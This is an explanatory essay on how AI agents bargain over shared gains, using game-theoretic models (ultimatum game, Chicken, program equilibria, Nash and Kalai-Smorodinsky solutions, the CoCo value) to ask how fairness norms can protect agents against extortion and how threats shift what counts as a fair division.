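# Fairness norms as a defence against extortion in bargaining between AI agents

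## How agents divide a gain, and why accepting any deal invites unfair ones

Bargaining is how parties who can gain from cooperating decide how to divide the gain. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal on somebody's behalf without asking for approval at every step, have now begun to bargain. In Project Deal, an experiment inside the AI company Anthropic, 69 employees told agents running on the company's Claude models what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals with one another in Slack channels without the employees stepping in. *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that they closed 186 deals for more than 500 items, worth over 4,000 dollars in all. In some comparisons, agents on the more capable model sold the same kind of item for more or bought it for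 less, and the employees did not always notice.

An agent that may face a stronger or more ruthless counterpart needs a rule for which deals to refuse. Fairness norms are one family of such rules. Many agents share a standard for fair division, and they refuse demands beyond it often enough that agents do not benefit from making them. The hope is that this also protects them against extortion, which is roughly the use of threats to get more than a fair share. But the problem these norms address arises even when two agents are dividing ten units and neither makes threats.

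### Ten units

Agents A and B can do a job together that neither can do alone. The job yields 10 units. They must agree beforehand on how to split the units, or each gets nothing.

Units here measure payoff, which is how much an outcome is worth to an agent or to the person it acts for. When outcomes are uncertain, the relevant number is the expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of 8 or nothing is worth 4. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which gave the subject its modern form, uses numbers of this kind. Multiplying all of one agent's payoffs by three would not change its choices, so the numbers don't establish that A's unit equals B's. The example assumes that the units are comparable and that 5 each is the fair point, meaning the division that is fair by an agent's standard.

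Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes the general problem as a set of payoff pairs that the two parties could reach by agreement, plus the pair they get without one. That last pair is the disagreement point, here (0, 0). The surplus is the total the parties gain by agreeing, here 10. If A could earn 2 units on its own, the disagreement point would move to (2, 0) and the surplus would shrink to 8.

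Some agreements waste part of the surplus. If A and B settled on 4 each and threw 2 units away, both could do better. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no party can gain unless another loses. In the example, it contains every division that adds up to 10, including both 9 to 1 and 5 to 5. Efficiency therefore doesn't determine which of these divisions to choose, which is what the agents disagree about.

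Nash's model assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The worst A can do to B is walk away. The ten-unit example keeps this assumption, so everything that goes wrong in it results from demands and refusals alone.

### Two games

How the agents divide a gain depends on the bargaining rules, and two sets of rules are enough for most of the argument about fairness norms.

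In the ultimatum game, agent A proposes a share *x* for itself and a share *y* for agent B, with *x* + *y* = 10. If B accepts, they receive those shares. If B refuses, both receive 0, and there is no second round.

To predict play, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of policies where neither agent can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own policy. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it might meet. Suppose B's policy is to accept 3 or more and refuse anything less, and A offers 3. If A offers less, it gets nothing, and if it offers more, it keeps fewer units. B can only lose by refusing the 3. These policies therefore form an equilibrium, and the same reasoning works for any other threshold. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) points out that every division of the sum can result from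 some equilibrium.

The standard way to narrow down the equilibria is to consider what B would do once A has made an offer. B would accept even 1 unit, since the alternative is nothing. A foresees this and offers the smallest positive amount. The equilibria that remain are called subgame perfect, meaning that each policy is still the best choice at every point of the game, including points that play never reaches. In the ultimatum game, they give the proposer nearly everything.

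In the experiments that Güth and Kocher survey, however, human proposers offer around 40 to 50 percent on average, and responders almost always accept such offers. Acceptance falls as offers shrink and approaches zero quite quickly below 20 percent. At these rates of refusal, proposers earn most by offering about 40 percent or an equal split. The refusals therefore give people something close to a fairness-based defence against extortion, although nobody designed it.

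Chicken has no proposer. The game is named after a contest in which two drivers head for each other on a narrow road. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins, and if neither swerves they crash. When two agents play it over ten units, each chooses at the same moment either to insist on 8 or to yield. If both yield, they split the units equally. If both insist, there is no deal, because their claims add up to 16. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

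| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A insists** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

An agent does better by yielding to one that insists (2 instead of 0) and by insisting against one that yields (8 instead of 5). So there are two equilibria in which one agent insists and the other yields, and each agent prefers the one in which it insists. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. If B insists with probability *p*, A expects 8(1 − *p*) from insisting and 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p* from yielding, and these are equal at *p* = 3/5. When each agent insists with this probability, both insist 36 percent of the time and get nothing. Each expects 3.2 units overall, well below the 5 they would get by both yielding.

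A driver can break this symmetry by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver must then swerve or crash. This is a commitment, a binding choice of future behaviour that others can verify. Human bargainers usually find commitments hard to arrange.

### What is particular to AI agents

The agents in Project Deal all came from one company, but agents that bargain with each other usually will not. Exame mentions Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that lets agents from different companies exchange information and coordinate tasks. Two such agents may have different training and different principals (the people or organisations they represent), and their developers may not have considered whether the agents' ideas of a reasonable deal are compatible.

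Software agents could in principle also inspect each other's code, whereas people can only guess how stubborn a counterpart is. Game theorists model this with program games, in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input before it acts. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player can improve its expected payoff by replacing its program after seeing the other's.

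The standard demonstration uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so ordinary play has a single Nash equilibrium, at (2, 2), which lies off the Pareto frontier. Now let each player submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. This method is brittle, however, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that a slightly different version of the same program breaks the match and both sides defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) removed the need for identical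 code in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* by building agents that reason about what they can prove about each other. These agents never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

Reading each other's code can lead agents to an efficient deal, but it does not determine how they divide the gain. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* restates a general result for program games: any feasible combination of payoffs can be achieved in some program equilibrium if it gives each player more than it could secure against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. In the ten-unit example, both a 5 to 5 split and a 9 to 1 split meet this condition.

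Real agents have had mixed success at reading each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have made another approach feasible, and the paper has a model interpret strategies written in prose instead. Exact knowledge is possible for small programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) provides machine-checked proofs of the outcome for every pairing in a library of eight programs, some of which an AI agent produced. An agent whose behaviour comes from a large neural network has no comparably short text to check, unless it really follows a written strategy.

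When agents can read each other's policies, they can also use those policies to make commitments. In a program game, as DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé describe it in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), each submitted program is a commitment to act in a certain way depending on the other programs. An agent can bind itself to cooperate and so earn trust, or it can make itself unable to back down in order to pressure others to yield. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists both uses and warns that credible commitments may also make threats credible and extortion easier. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites similar results about inspection. Agents that can simulate each other cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but simulation can also leave them worse off because it makes new threats possible.

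### Accepting and refusing

Suppose B follows the textbook policy of accepting any offer above zero in the ultimatum game, and A can see this. If the smallest possible offer is 1 unit, A has no reason to offer 5, or even 2, and B will get 1 unit from A and from every other proposer that reads its policy. Each acceptance is sensible taken alone, since 1 is more than 0, but B receives such low offers because proposers know it will accept them. An agent is exploitable in this sense when its policy makes it profitable for others to demand more than the fair point gives them.

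The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worked through a similar case in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Two agents that know each other's source code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Cooperating throughout gives (12, 12) and defecting throughout gives (8, 8). One agent then finds that the other will cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth, but only if the first cooperates in all four. The result would be (9, 14). Compared with the 8 that each gets without a bargain, the first agent would gain 1 and the second 6, whereas full cooperation would gain each of them 4. Yudkowsky considers it obvious that a rational agent should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8. If an agent accepted, anyone who could read its code would offer it only this bargain.

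So B might refuse everything below 5. If B were human, A might doubt this, because B would give up 4 units by refusing an offer of 4 and could change its mind. But if A can read B's policy and verify that it binds, A knows that B won't accept less than 5. If A cares only about its own payoff, it will then offer exactly 5. B is now protected by the same visibility that would make it a target if it accepted any deal.

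The protection depends on how closely the two sides agree on what is fair. Suppose A follows a fixed policy that puts the fair division at 5.1 to 4.9, perhaps because its developers counted some cost differently. B refuses, and gives up 4.9 units over a difference of 0.1. The result is worse still when both sides hold firm. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two AI assistants that must agree on a meeting slot, where each principal prefers a different one. Each side submits a program that always demands its own favourite slot, expecting the other's program to read it and give way. Although both programs can read each other perfectly well, neither gives way, and the meeting does not take place.

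Lowering the threshold a little does not solve B's problem. Suppose three quarters of the proposers B meets read its policy and offer the least it will accept, while the other quarter always offer 4 because they honestly believe a 6 to 4 split is fair. With a threshold of 5, B gets 5 from the first group and nothing from the second, so it averages 3.75 and a quarter of all deals fail. With a threshold of 4, every deal succeeds and B gets 4 each time. B gains from the concession, but so do the proposers who would have offered 5 and now keep 6. They also learn that they can gain by appearing stubborn. If fewer than one in five proposers were stubborn, B would get more by holding out for 5. The better threshold therefore depends on a proportion that B may not know and that other agents have an interest in misrepresenting.

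Any defence against unfair demands therefore has two goals. It should keep outcomes near the Pareto frontier, so that agents with somewhat different policies still get most of the surplus, and it should ensure that no agent gains by demanding more than the fair point gives it. These goals conflict because B can only defend itself by refusing, and each refusal sends both agents to the disagreement point. If all proposers read B's policy correctly and adapted to it, B would never have to refuse and no surplus would be lost. But B may have to refuse proposers that misread the policy, cannot adapt to it, or sincerely hold another standard of fairness. A fixed threshold is a crude way to handle these cases, because a tiny difference between offers near the threshold decides whether the agents share the whole surplus or lose it.

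## What separates extortion from hard bargaining

In the ten-unit game, the worst A can do to B is refuse to work with it, but many counterparts can do more harm than that. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats between agents, gives a simple case. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

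Bob's choice resembles B's choice about a low offer. If Alice presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. If he pays, she has $11,000 and he has $9,000. Both prefer the payment, so one could describe it as a deal with a surplus of $10,500, of which Alice takes only $1,500. An even split would have Bob pay her $4,750. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise treats the payoff structure of extortion as equivalent to that of bargaining over gains from trade. But an agent that wants to trade freely and also resist extortion has to tell the two apart. In *Duller blackmail definitions*, Armstrong (2013) gave this as his reason for wanting a definition, and the forum debate below his post covers most of the difficulties.

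### Two tests for a threat

A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies. Two tests help to distinguish threats from other conditional statements. A statement meets the cost test if carrying out the harm would leave the speaker worse off than if it had never made the threat. It meets the purpose test if the harm is meant only to change the target's behaviour, which we can check by considering whether the speaker would still go ahead if the target could never comply. Suppose Alice says she will press a button that harms Bob unless he sends her money. Her statement meets both tests if pressing the button would lose her $500 and she would have no reason to press it if Bob had no way of sending money.

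The size of the demand does not determine whether a threat is extortion. Armstrong imagined a blackmailer who would return compromising letters in exchange for an evening's conversation. Yudkowsky replied that this was still "formal blackmail" if publishing the letters would leave the blackmailer worse off, because the blackmailer would not bother if the target ignored such threats. The legality of the harmful act does not settle the question either, because, as the law article *Truth and Consequences* (1993) points out, people do not always have a right to threaten what they are free to do.

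Unlike a threat, a price leaves the buyer where he was before if he refuses it. If he won't pay $40 for a lamp, the seller keeps the lamp. A warning describes something that the speaker would not bring about just to win a concession, such as "my principal's budget runs out on Friday, and after that I can't buy". In a walk-away, the speaker leaves because it has a better option, like a seller who turns down $35 because the shop next door pays $39. Speakers have a motive to present threats as warnings. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of a negotiator who says he is personally happy with the terms but isn't sure he can control his army when it arrives.

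### Five hard cases

A lender tells a borrower to pay the mortgage or lose the house. Repossession normally recovers some of the lender's money, and the lender would go ahead even if it knew that the borrower could never pay. By both tests this is not a threat, and a borrower who ignores it on principle will lose the house. The cost test becomes less clear if legal fees and a forced sale would cost more than the house brings in, but the lender repossesses anyway because it gains overall by keeping its other borrowers paying. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that such effects on reputation can be counted as part of the payoffs. By the same accounting, however, a gang that burns down one shop to keep the rest of the street paying would not be making a threat either. The purpose test does count the gang's demand as a threat if it covers everyone whose behaviour the speaker hopes to change,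 but then it also counts the loss-making repossession as one. The two cases still differ because the borrower agreed to the terms and got a loan in return.

Tax enforcement meets both tests more plainly. Imprisoning an evader costs the state money, and the state would have little reason to do it if punishment never made anyone pay. If extortion means using a threat to obtain more than the fair point gives, then whether tax enforcement is extortion also depends on whether the tax is fair. A taxpayer who pays a reasonable share for roads and courts has a poor case for calling it extortion, while one who considers the tax unfair will disagree. *Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. Such a law is technically extortion for an egoist who would otherwise not help, but the average person gains from it, and one can also interpret it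 as a trade.

A boulder rolling towards a driver has no interests, and nobody set it rolling to obtain anything, so it is not a threat under either test. The driver should swerve, because swerving does not cause more boulders to roll.

Suppose an agent playing Chicken deletes the part of its program that could yield. To its opponent, it behaves just like the boulder. At the moment of the crash the agent has no choice left, so there is little point in asking what it would do if the opponent couldn't comply. The tests have to apply to the earlier decision. If the agent altered itself because it expected others to swerve, and would not have done so otherwise, the alteration was a threat. An agent could also rewrite its preferences so that it enjoys the harm, and the cost test would give the wrong answer unless applied to the agent as it was before the rewrite. But the opponent may see only the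 finished program, and a careless developer who never considered that their program would meet anyone might have written an identical one. Yielding encourages more programs altered as threats, but not more careless ones.

A representative sent without authority to negotiate can present an offer but cannot change it, so the tests for extortion have to apply to whoever wrote its instructions. A company that fixes its terms because haggling takes time has posted a price, but one that withholds authority so that no argument can reach it, even though it would lose if the deal failed, is doing much the same as an agent that deliberately makes itself unable to respond to argument. The instructions look identical in both cases, and the company may have had both reasons. An AI agent with a price limit from its principal is in the same position as the representative. Even when the motive is clear,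 it remains to be decided whether letting a deal fail counts as harm.

### Harm compared with what

Ordinary haggling can meet both tests. Armstrong imagines owning a collectible that he values at £9 and committing himself to reject any offer of £10 or less. Turning down £9.50 would cost him 50 pence, and he would do it only to make the buyer pay more. He could find no formal difference between this and blackmail.

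Richard Kennaway, one of the commenters, proposed that blackmail differs from hard bargaining because it leaves the target worse off than if nobody had made the threat, whether the target yields or refuses. A buyer who turns down the seller's MacGuffin is where he was before. Armstrong answered that the seller's commitment also makes the buyer worse off than he would have been without it. Kennaway, using a different baseline, replied that it does not make the buyer worse off than if the negotiation had never begun.

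*Extortion and trade negotiations* defines extortion by comparing outcomes with a default, which is what happens if nobody makes a threat. Surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter and worse than the default for the victim. Carrying out the threat must be worse than the default for both, and worse for the extorter than backing down. Alice's threat meets these conditions if the default is $10,000 each, because surrender gives her $11,000 and Bob $9,000, while pressing the button gives her $9,500 and Bob nothing. A threat to walk away does not meet them if the default is no deal, and the essay describes trade negotiations as a series of such threats from both sides.

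Whether A is extorting B in the ten-unit game depends on the baseline. Suppose A has bound itself to accept nothing less than 8 units, so that B gets 2 by agreeing and 0 by refusing. If the baseline is what B would have had without ever meeting A, which is 0, B loses nothing either way and A is only bargaining hard. If the baseline is the fair deal, which gives B 5, B loses 3 units by agreeing and 5 by refusing, and A looks like an extorter.

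Both baselines have drawbacks. Under "worse than if I had never met you", even a very lopsided deal counts as harmless when the alternative to a deal is terrible. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes two people who will both die unless they trade water for food, and asks whether an outcome that neither would ever want can serve as the default. The baseline "worse than the fair deal" counts too much as harm. A proposer who sincerely believes that 5.1 to 4.9 is the fair division would be harming B by asking for it.

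One solution is to use both baselines. A party threatens harm if it says it will leave the other worse off than if they had never met, and it extorts if it uses that threat to seek more than the fair point gives it. A's demand for 8 units is then unfair but contains no threat. Suppose A adds that, unless B agrees, it will wreck equipment of B's worth 3 units, losing 1 unit itself. Refusing could now leave B at −3, so A is extorting B by using a threat to get 8 units instead of 5. A threat can also back a fair demand. *Extortion and trade negotiations* says that many boycotts of the civil rights movement would count as extortion, depending on the default. Under the definition above, they would be threats but not extortion, because the boycotters demanded only fair treatment.

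The baseline "if I had never met you" is still hard to apply to parties with a long history. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the Americans took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviet default was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans did in Turkey. Even a contract can leave the baseline open. In *Semi open thread blackmail*, a maker agrees to build a car for £100, and the contract does not mention the colour because black paint costs £1 and green costs £150. The buyer much prefers black. If the maker demands extra money not to paint the car green, the contract alone does not establish that the demand is wrong. Kennaway thought the case easy, since both sides could reasonably presume a black car. But this presumption comes from shared expectations, which two separately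 built agents may not have.

Armstrong had hoped to distinguish threats from offers without reference to a default, but he did not find a way. *Extortion and trade negotiations* concludes that having a known default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their behaviour once they know what it is.

### Yudkowsky's condition

Another approach restricts which outcomes an agent may accept, without first classifying the other side's behaviour. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky assumes that some method for finding the fair outcome already exists, and calls it "magical" because he does not supply it. Under his condition, an agent should do worse than the fair outcome only if its opponent does too. If bargaining fails, it should do worse than the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent does too.

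Alice and Bob have nothing to gain by trading, so the fair outcome is that each keeps $10,000, as happens in the equilibrium where she doesn't press the button and he pays nothing. If Bob gives in, he drops to $9,000 and Alice rises to $11,000, which breaks both parts of the condition. If he refuses and she presses the button, he loses everything, but the condition permits this because she loses $500. In the hard bargaining case, the condition likewise forbids B to accept 2 units while A takes 8, and permits both to end with 0. It therefore treats extortion and hard bargaining the same way, at least when the demand is unfair.

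The condition places no limit on how much an agent may lose, as long as its opponent loses something too. Bob satisfies it even if he loses $10,000 to avoid paying $1,000. Refusing to pay is reasonable only if a policy of refusing makes such threats rare enough, which it may do if Alice can predict that she would gain nothing by spending $500.

The second part has the baseline problem too, because a game can have several equilibria. Suppose Alice's policy is to press the button unless Bob pays, and Bob's policy is to pay when she threatens him. Neither can gain by changing only their own policy, so this too is a Nash equilibrium, with $11,000 for Alice and $9,000 for Bob. If this equilibrium is the baseline, Bob's payment does not violate the second part. The second part rules out giving in only if we first decide that the equilibrium without threats is the relevant one.

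### Whether refusing an unfair offer is itself a threat

B's own defence looks suspicious by the same tests. If B refuses an offer of 4 units, B loses those 4 and A loses 6, and B refuses only because it wants proposers to offer 5. A commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* described Yudkowsky's idea of penalising the other side for unfairness as "pure blackmail". The commenter was still willing to give in to this sort of blackmail, where the party that complies loses nothing by it.

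One reply is that B's refusal doesn't harm A, because it leaves A with 0, which is what A would have had if they had never met. Alice's button, by contrast, takes away money that Bob already had. This reply is persuasive when both sides can tolerate the disagreement point, but much less so for the two people with food and water, where one person's refusal kills the other. Armstrong made the same objection using a seller whose bauble can save a civilisation. The seller refuses any price below 99.9 percent of that civilisation's value but leaves the buyers free to decline.

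A second reply is that even if B's refusal is a threat, it is not extortion, because B seeks only the fair point. If A complies, it still gets 5 units more than it would have had alone, whereas Bob ends up $1,000 poorer than if Alice had left him in peace. But this reply works only if A accepts B's standard of fairness. If A believes that 6 to 4 is fair, it will see B's refusal as an attempt to extort 1 unit.

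Oscar Cunningham, commenting on Armstrong's post, accepted the formal similarity and argued that blackmail and trade both divide a gain, so an agent should insist on its fair share in either. For Alice and Bob, the gain is the $10,500 they save if she doesn't press the button, $500 of it hers and $10,000 his. The natural division is for each to keep their own part. Cunningham calls such a division a Schelling point, meaning a solution that people expect each other to choose because it stands out. Alice demands more than this division gives her, so Bob refuses her for the same reason that B refuses an offer of 4. This rule has the advantage that agents don't need to classify demands, but its result depends entirely on which division stands out. If an even split stood out instead, Bob would owe Alice $4,750. Another commenter, wedrifid, suggested, only about two-thirds seriously, that calling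 something extortion is what deciding to refuse in an ultimatum game feels like from the inside.

The most useful way to distinguish extortion from hard bargaining is by what each encourages. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, giving in to a threat gives others a reason to make threats, while a successful bargain makes others more likely to offer trades. Most agents are therefore worse off because extortion exists. Retaliation is different because it responds to another agent's harmful or uncooperative act, and the prospect of it can keep agents cooperating. Refusing unfair offers resembles retaliation in this respect, since a proposer who makes fair offers never faces such a refusal. An agent can therefore have good reason to want others to refuse unfair offers, even though each refusal has the form of a threat. That reason weakens as agents' standards of fairness diverge, because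 even a proposer who bargains honestly may then be refused.

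## Which division is fair, and whether threats can change the answer

Both the definition of extortion and Yudkowsky's condition assume a fair point. In the ten-unit game this point was easy to find, because the agents were in the same position and their units were comparable. Economists have proposed several fairness standards for bargains that lack these features, and the standards can lead to very different divisions. They also differ in how they treat threats, and under some of them an agent that can do harm is entitled to a larger share even if it never does any.

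### Four standards applied to one bargain

Suppose A and B can carry out one of three projects together. One gives B 10 units and A nothing, another gives each of them 8, and the last gives A 20 and B nothing. If they fail to agree, neither gets anything, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). They can also choose the project by lottery. An even chance of the last two gives A 14 and B 4 on average. The Pareto frontier therefore consists of two lines, one from (0, 10) to (8, 8) and one from (8, 8) to (20, 0). If A gets *x*, the most B can get is 10 − *x*/4 on the upper line and 8 − 2(*x* − 8)/3 on the lower one.

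Nash's standard picks the outcome that maximises (*x* − *d*A)(*y* − *d*B), the product of the agents' gains over their disagreement payoffs *d*A and *d*B. Both disagreement payoffs are zero here, so the product is *xy*. Along the upper line it rises to 64 at (8, 8). On the lower line it equals *x*(40 − 2*x*)/3, which peaks at 66.7 when *x* = 10, so Nash's fair point is (10, 6.67). The agents reach it by running the even project with probability 5/6 and A's favourite with probability 1/6.

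The product looks arbitrary, but Nash derived it from four axioms, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out together with the proof:

- The outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- If the bargain is symmetric, the agents get equal payoffs.
- Changing the zero or the unit of one agent's payoffs does not change the actual deal (scale invariance).
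- If some options disappear but the chosen outcome is still available, the agents keep it (contraction independence).

Only Nash's standard satisfies all four axioms, and the example shows why. If we count A's payoffs in units of 10 and B's in units of 6.67, Nash's point becomes (1, 1). The projects are then at (0, 1.5), (0.8, 1.2) and (2, 0), and no available pair adds up to more than 2. A larger bargain containing every non-negative pair that adds up to 2 or less would be symmetric, so the first two axioms would require (1, 1). When we remove the added pairs, (1, 1) is still available, so contraction independence requires the agents to keep it.

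Contraction independence is the most disputed of these axioms. Suppose A and B learn that no deal can give A more than 12. A has lost its best outcomes and B has lost none of its own, yet Nash's point stays at (10, 6.67). The Kalai-Smorodinsky standard does respond to such losses, because it depends on each agent's aspiration payoff, the most that agent could get from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than no deal. Without the limit on A, these payoffs are 20 for A and 10 for B. Both agents get the same fraction of the gain from the disagreement point to their aspiration payoffs, so B gets half as much as A. The line *y* = *x*/2 meets the frontier at (11.43, 5.71), where each agent gets 57 percent of its aspiration payoff. With A limited to 12, this standard's fair point moves to (8.89, 7.41).

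Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's other three axioms and replaced contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which says that an agent should never lose from new options that leave the other's aspiration payoff unchanged. Nash's standard violates individual monotonicity. Suppose the agents discover a fourth project that pays A 16 and B 5. For any payoff to A, B can now get at least as much as before, but Nash's point moves to (14.67, 5.5) and B loses more than one unit. The Kalai-Smorodinsky point moves to (12.57, 6.29), and both agents gain. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) weakens contraction independence and obtains a family of standards, with Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's as extreme cases.

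The egalitarian standard gives both agents the same gain over the disagreement point and makes that gain as large as possible. In the example this is (8, 8). It satisfies an even stronger monotonicity axiom, under which no agent loses when the set of options grows. In some bargains, however, it selects an outcome where one agent could still gain without hurting the other.

The utilitarian standard maximises the sum of payoffs. The three projects' payoffs sum to 10, 16 and 20, so the utilitarian choice is (20, 0). The sum does not depend on the disagreement point, so in other bargains the utilitarian choice can leave an agent worse off than no deal. The fix Kıbrıs mentions is to consider only outcomes that every party likes at least as much as disagreement. That does not help B here, since B gets 0 with or without the deal.

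| Standard | What it does | A's payoff | B's payoff | Needs comparable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximises the product of gains | 10 | 6.67 | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equalises gains as fractions of aspirations | 11.43 | 5.71 | No |
| Egalitarian | Equalises gains | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Utilitarian | Maximises the sum of payoffs | 20 | 0 | Yes |

To see why the last column matters, suppose B's developers double all of B's payoff numbers, which does not affect B's choices. The projects are now worth (0, 20), (8, 16) and (20, 0). Nash's standard and the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard still give the same lotteries as before. The egalitarian standard now gives (11.43, 11.43), which is only 5.71 for B in the old units, a loss of more than 2. The utilitarian standard switches to the even project, because 24 is more than 20, and B gains 8 in the old units. Two agents from different developers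 have no common unit unless something like money supplies one, and each has a reason to report its payoffs in whatever unit helps it.

Under the scale-invariant standards, a side can gain from a subtler kind of misreporting, which is to misstate its attitude to risk. In Kıbrıs's main example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on European goods. If both sides value the tariff linearly, Nash's standard sets it at 1/2. If the candidate is risk-averse, so that a tariff of *t* is worth √*t* to it, the tariff falls to 1/3, or to 0.38 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky standard. Kıbrıs then lets both sides choose what attitude to risk they declare, and under Nash's standard each does best by claiming to be risk-neutral.

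Nash's standard still has a practical argument in its favour. When two parties take turns making offers, the equilibrium division approaches Nash's as both become more patient, a result that Kıbrıs credits to Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky. Self-interested agents might therefore arrive at roughly this division by haggling. However, separately built agents might not all adopt it, and agents with different standards would still face a bargaining problem.

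All four standards have a property that Kıbrıs calls welfarism, which means that their answers depend only on the possible payoffs and the disagreement point. So it makes no difference whether the disagreement point is bad because of the weather or because one party has threatened to cause damage.

### How a threat changes the fair point

The division of the ten units changes if A can destroy 4 of B's units by giving up 1 of its own. If A will do this whenever talks fail, the disagreement point is (−1, −4) instead of (0, 0), and Nash's standard maximises (*x* + 1)(*y* + 4) with *x* + *y* = 10. The two factors always add up to 15, so their product is largest when each is 7.5, which gives A 6.5 units and B 3.5. The agents do the job and A destroys nothing, but B gets 1.5 units less than before.

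Nash proposed in 1953 that bargainers should choose such threats deliberately. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, describe his procedure, known as variable-threat bargaining. Each player first announces what it will do if there is no agreement, and the two announcements determine the disagreement point. The players then apply Nash's standard from that point. If the threats would leave A with *t*A and B with *t*B, A gets *t*A plus half the surplus of 10 − *t*A − *t*B, which comes to 5 + (*t*A − *t*B)/2. A therefore wants the threat that maximises *t*A − *t*B, even if *t*A is negative. Walking away makes the difference 0. Destroying makes it −1 − (−4) = 3, which gives A an extra 1.5 units. Any threat that would hurt B more than A raises A's payoff in the same way.

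Switching to a different fairness standard may not help. Kalai and Kalai point out that when players can pay each other freely, all the major bargaining and arbitration solutions coincide, because each gives the players equal gains over the threat point.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach this common answer without a separate stage for announcing threats. Their cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, splits any two-player game with side payments into two simpler games. If an outcome pays the players *U*A and *U*B, then:

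*U*A = (*U*A + *U*B)/2 + (*U*A − *U*B)/2

*U*B = (*U*A + *U*B)/2 − (*U*A − *U*B)/2

The first term is the same for both players, so in that part of the game they have identical interests and pick the best outcome. The second terms are exact opposites, so that part is a zero-sum game, and its standard solution gives each player the best result it can guarantee. A player's CoCo value is the sum of its results in the two parts.

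To apply this to the ten units, we need to know what each agent can do. Suppose a client pays each agent 5 units when the job is done, and the agents can transfer units afterwards.

| | B works | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A refuses** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A refuses and destroys** | −1, −4 | −1, −4 |

In the cooperative part, the best average is 5. In the competitive part, A's score is half the difference between the payoffs, which is 0 in the first two rows and 1.5 in the third. A can guarantee itself a score of 1.5 by playing the third row. The CoCo value is therefore 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 for A and 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 for B. To reach this division, both agents work and B pays A 1.5 units. Without the third row, the split would be 5 to 5.

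Kalai and Kalai offer the CoCo value as a recommendation for an arbitrator, or for players who want to reach a fair and efficient deal themselves. When players can commit themselves, a game has very many equilibria, as we saw with program games, so the players need some way to choose one. The CoCo value also gives reasonable results in ordinary competition. In one of their examples, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1. Without a deal, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most in total, $680, if the first vendor went to the beach and the second to the airport. The CoCo value is $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second, so the first pays the second $160 for moving and each gains $140.

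The players in that example only sell hot dogs. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor considers what happens when players can invent new ways to hurt each other. If one player acquires an option that it doesn't care about but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value entitles it to $500 for leaving the option unused. Agents that adopted this standard would thus have an incentive to develop ever nastier threats, and a fairness norm cannot protect agents against threats that its own standard rewards. They could also deny that this was extortion, since the threat has already made 6.5 to 3.5 the fair point and A asks for no more than that.

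### Fallbacks that are not chosen to hurt

The CoCo value is the only one that satisfies Kalai and Kalai's axioms, so a threat-resistant alternative has to break at least one of them. Diffractor blames monotonicity in actions, the axiom that gaining an option never lowers a player's value. The game of Chicken is a counterexample. If your car was built without a steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves and you do well, but once you are able to swerve, the opponent can demand that you sometimes do. Being able to refrain from harm can also weaken someone's position. You might pay a lot to someone who would otherwise hurt you through no choice of their own, but that doesn't commit you to paying someone who could just as well leave you alone.

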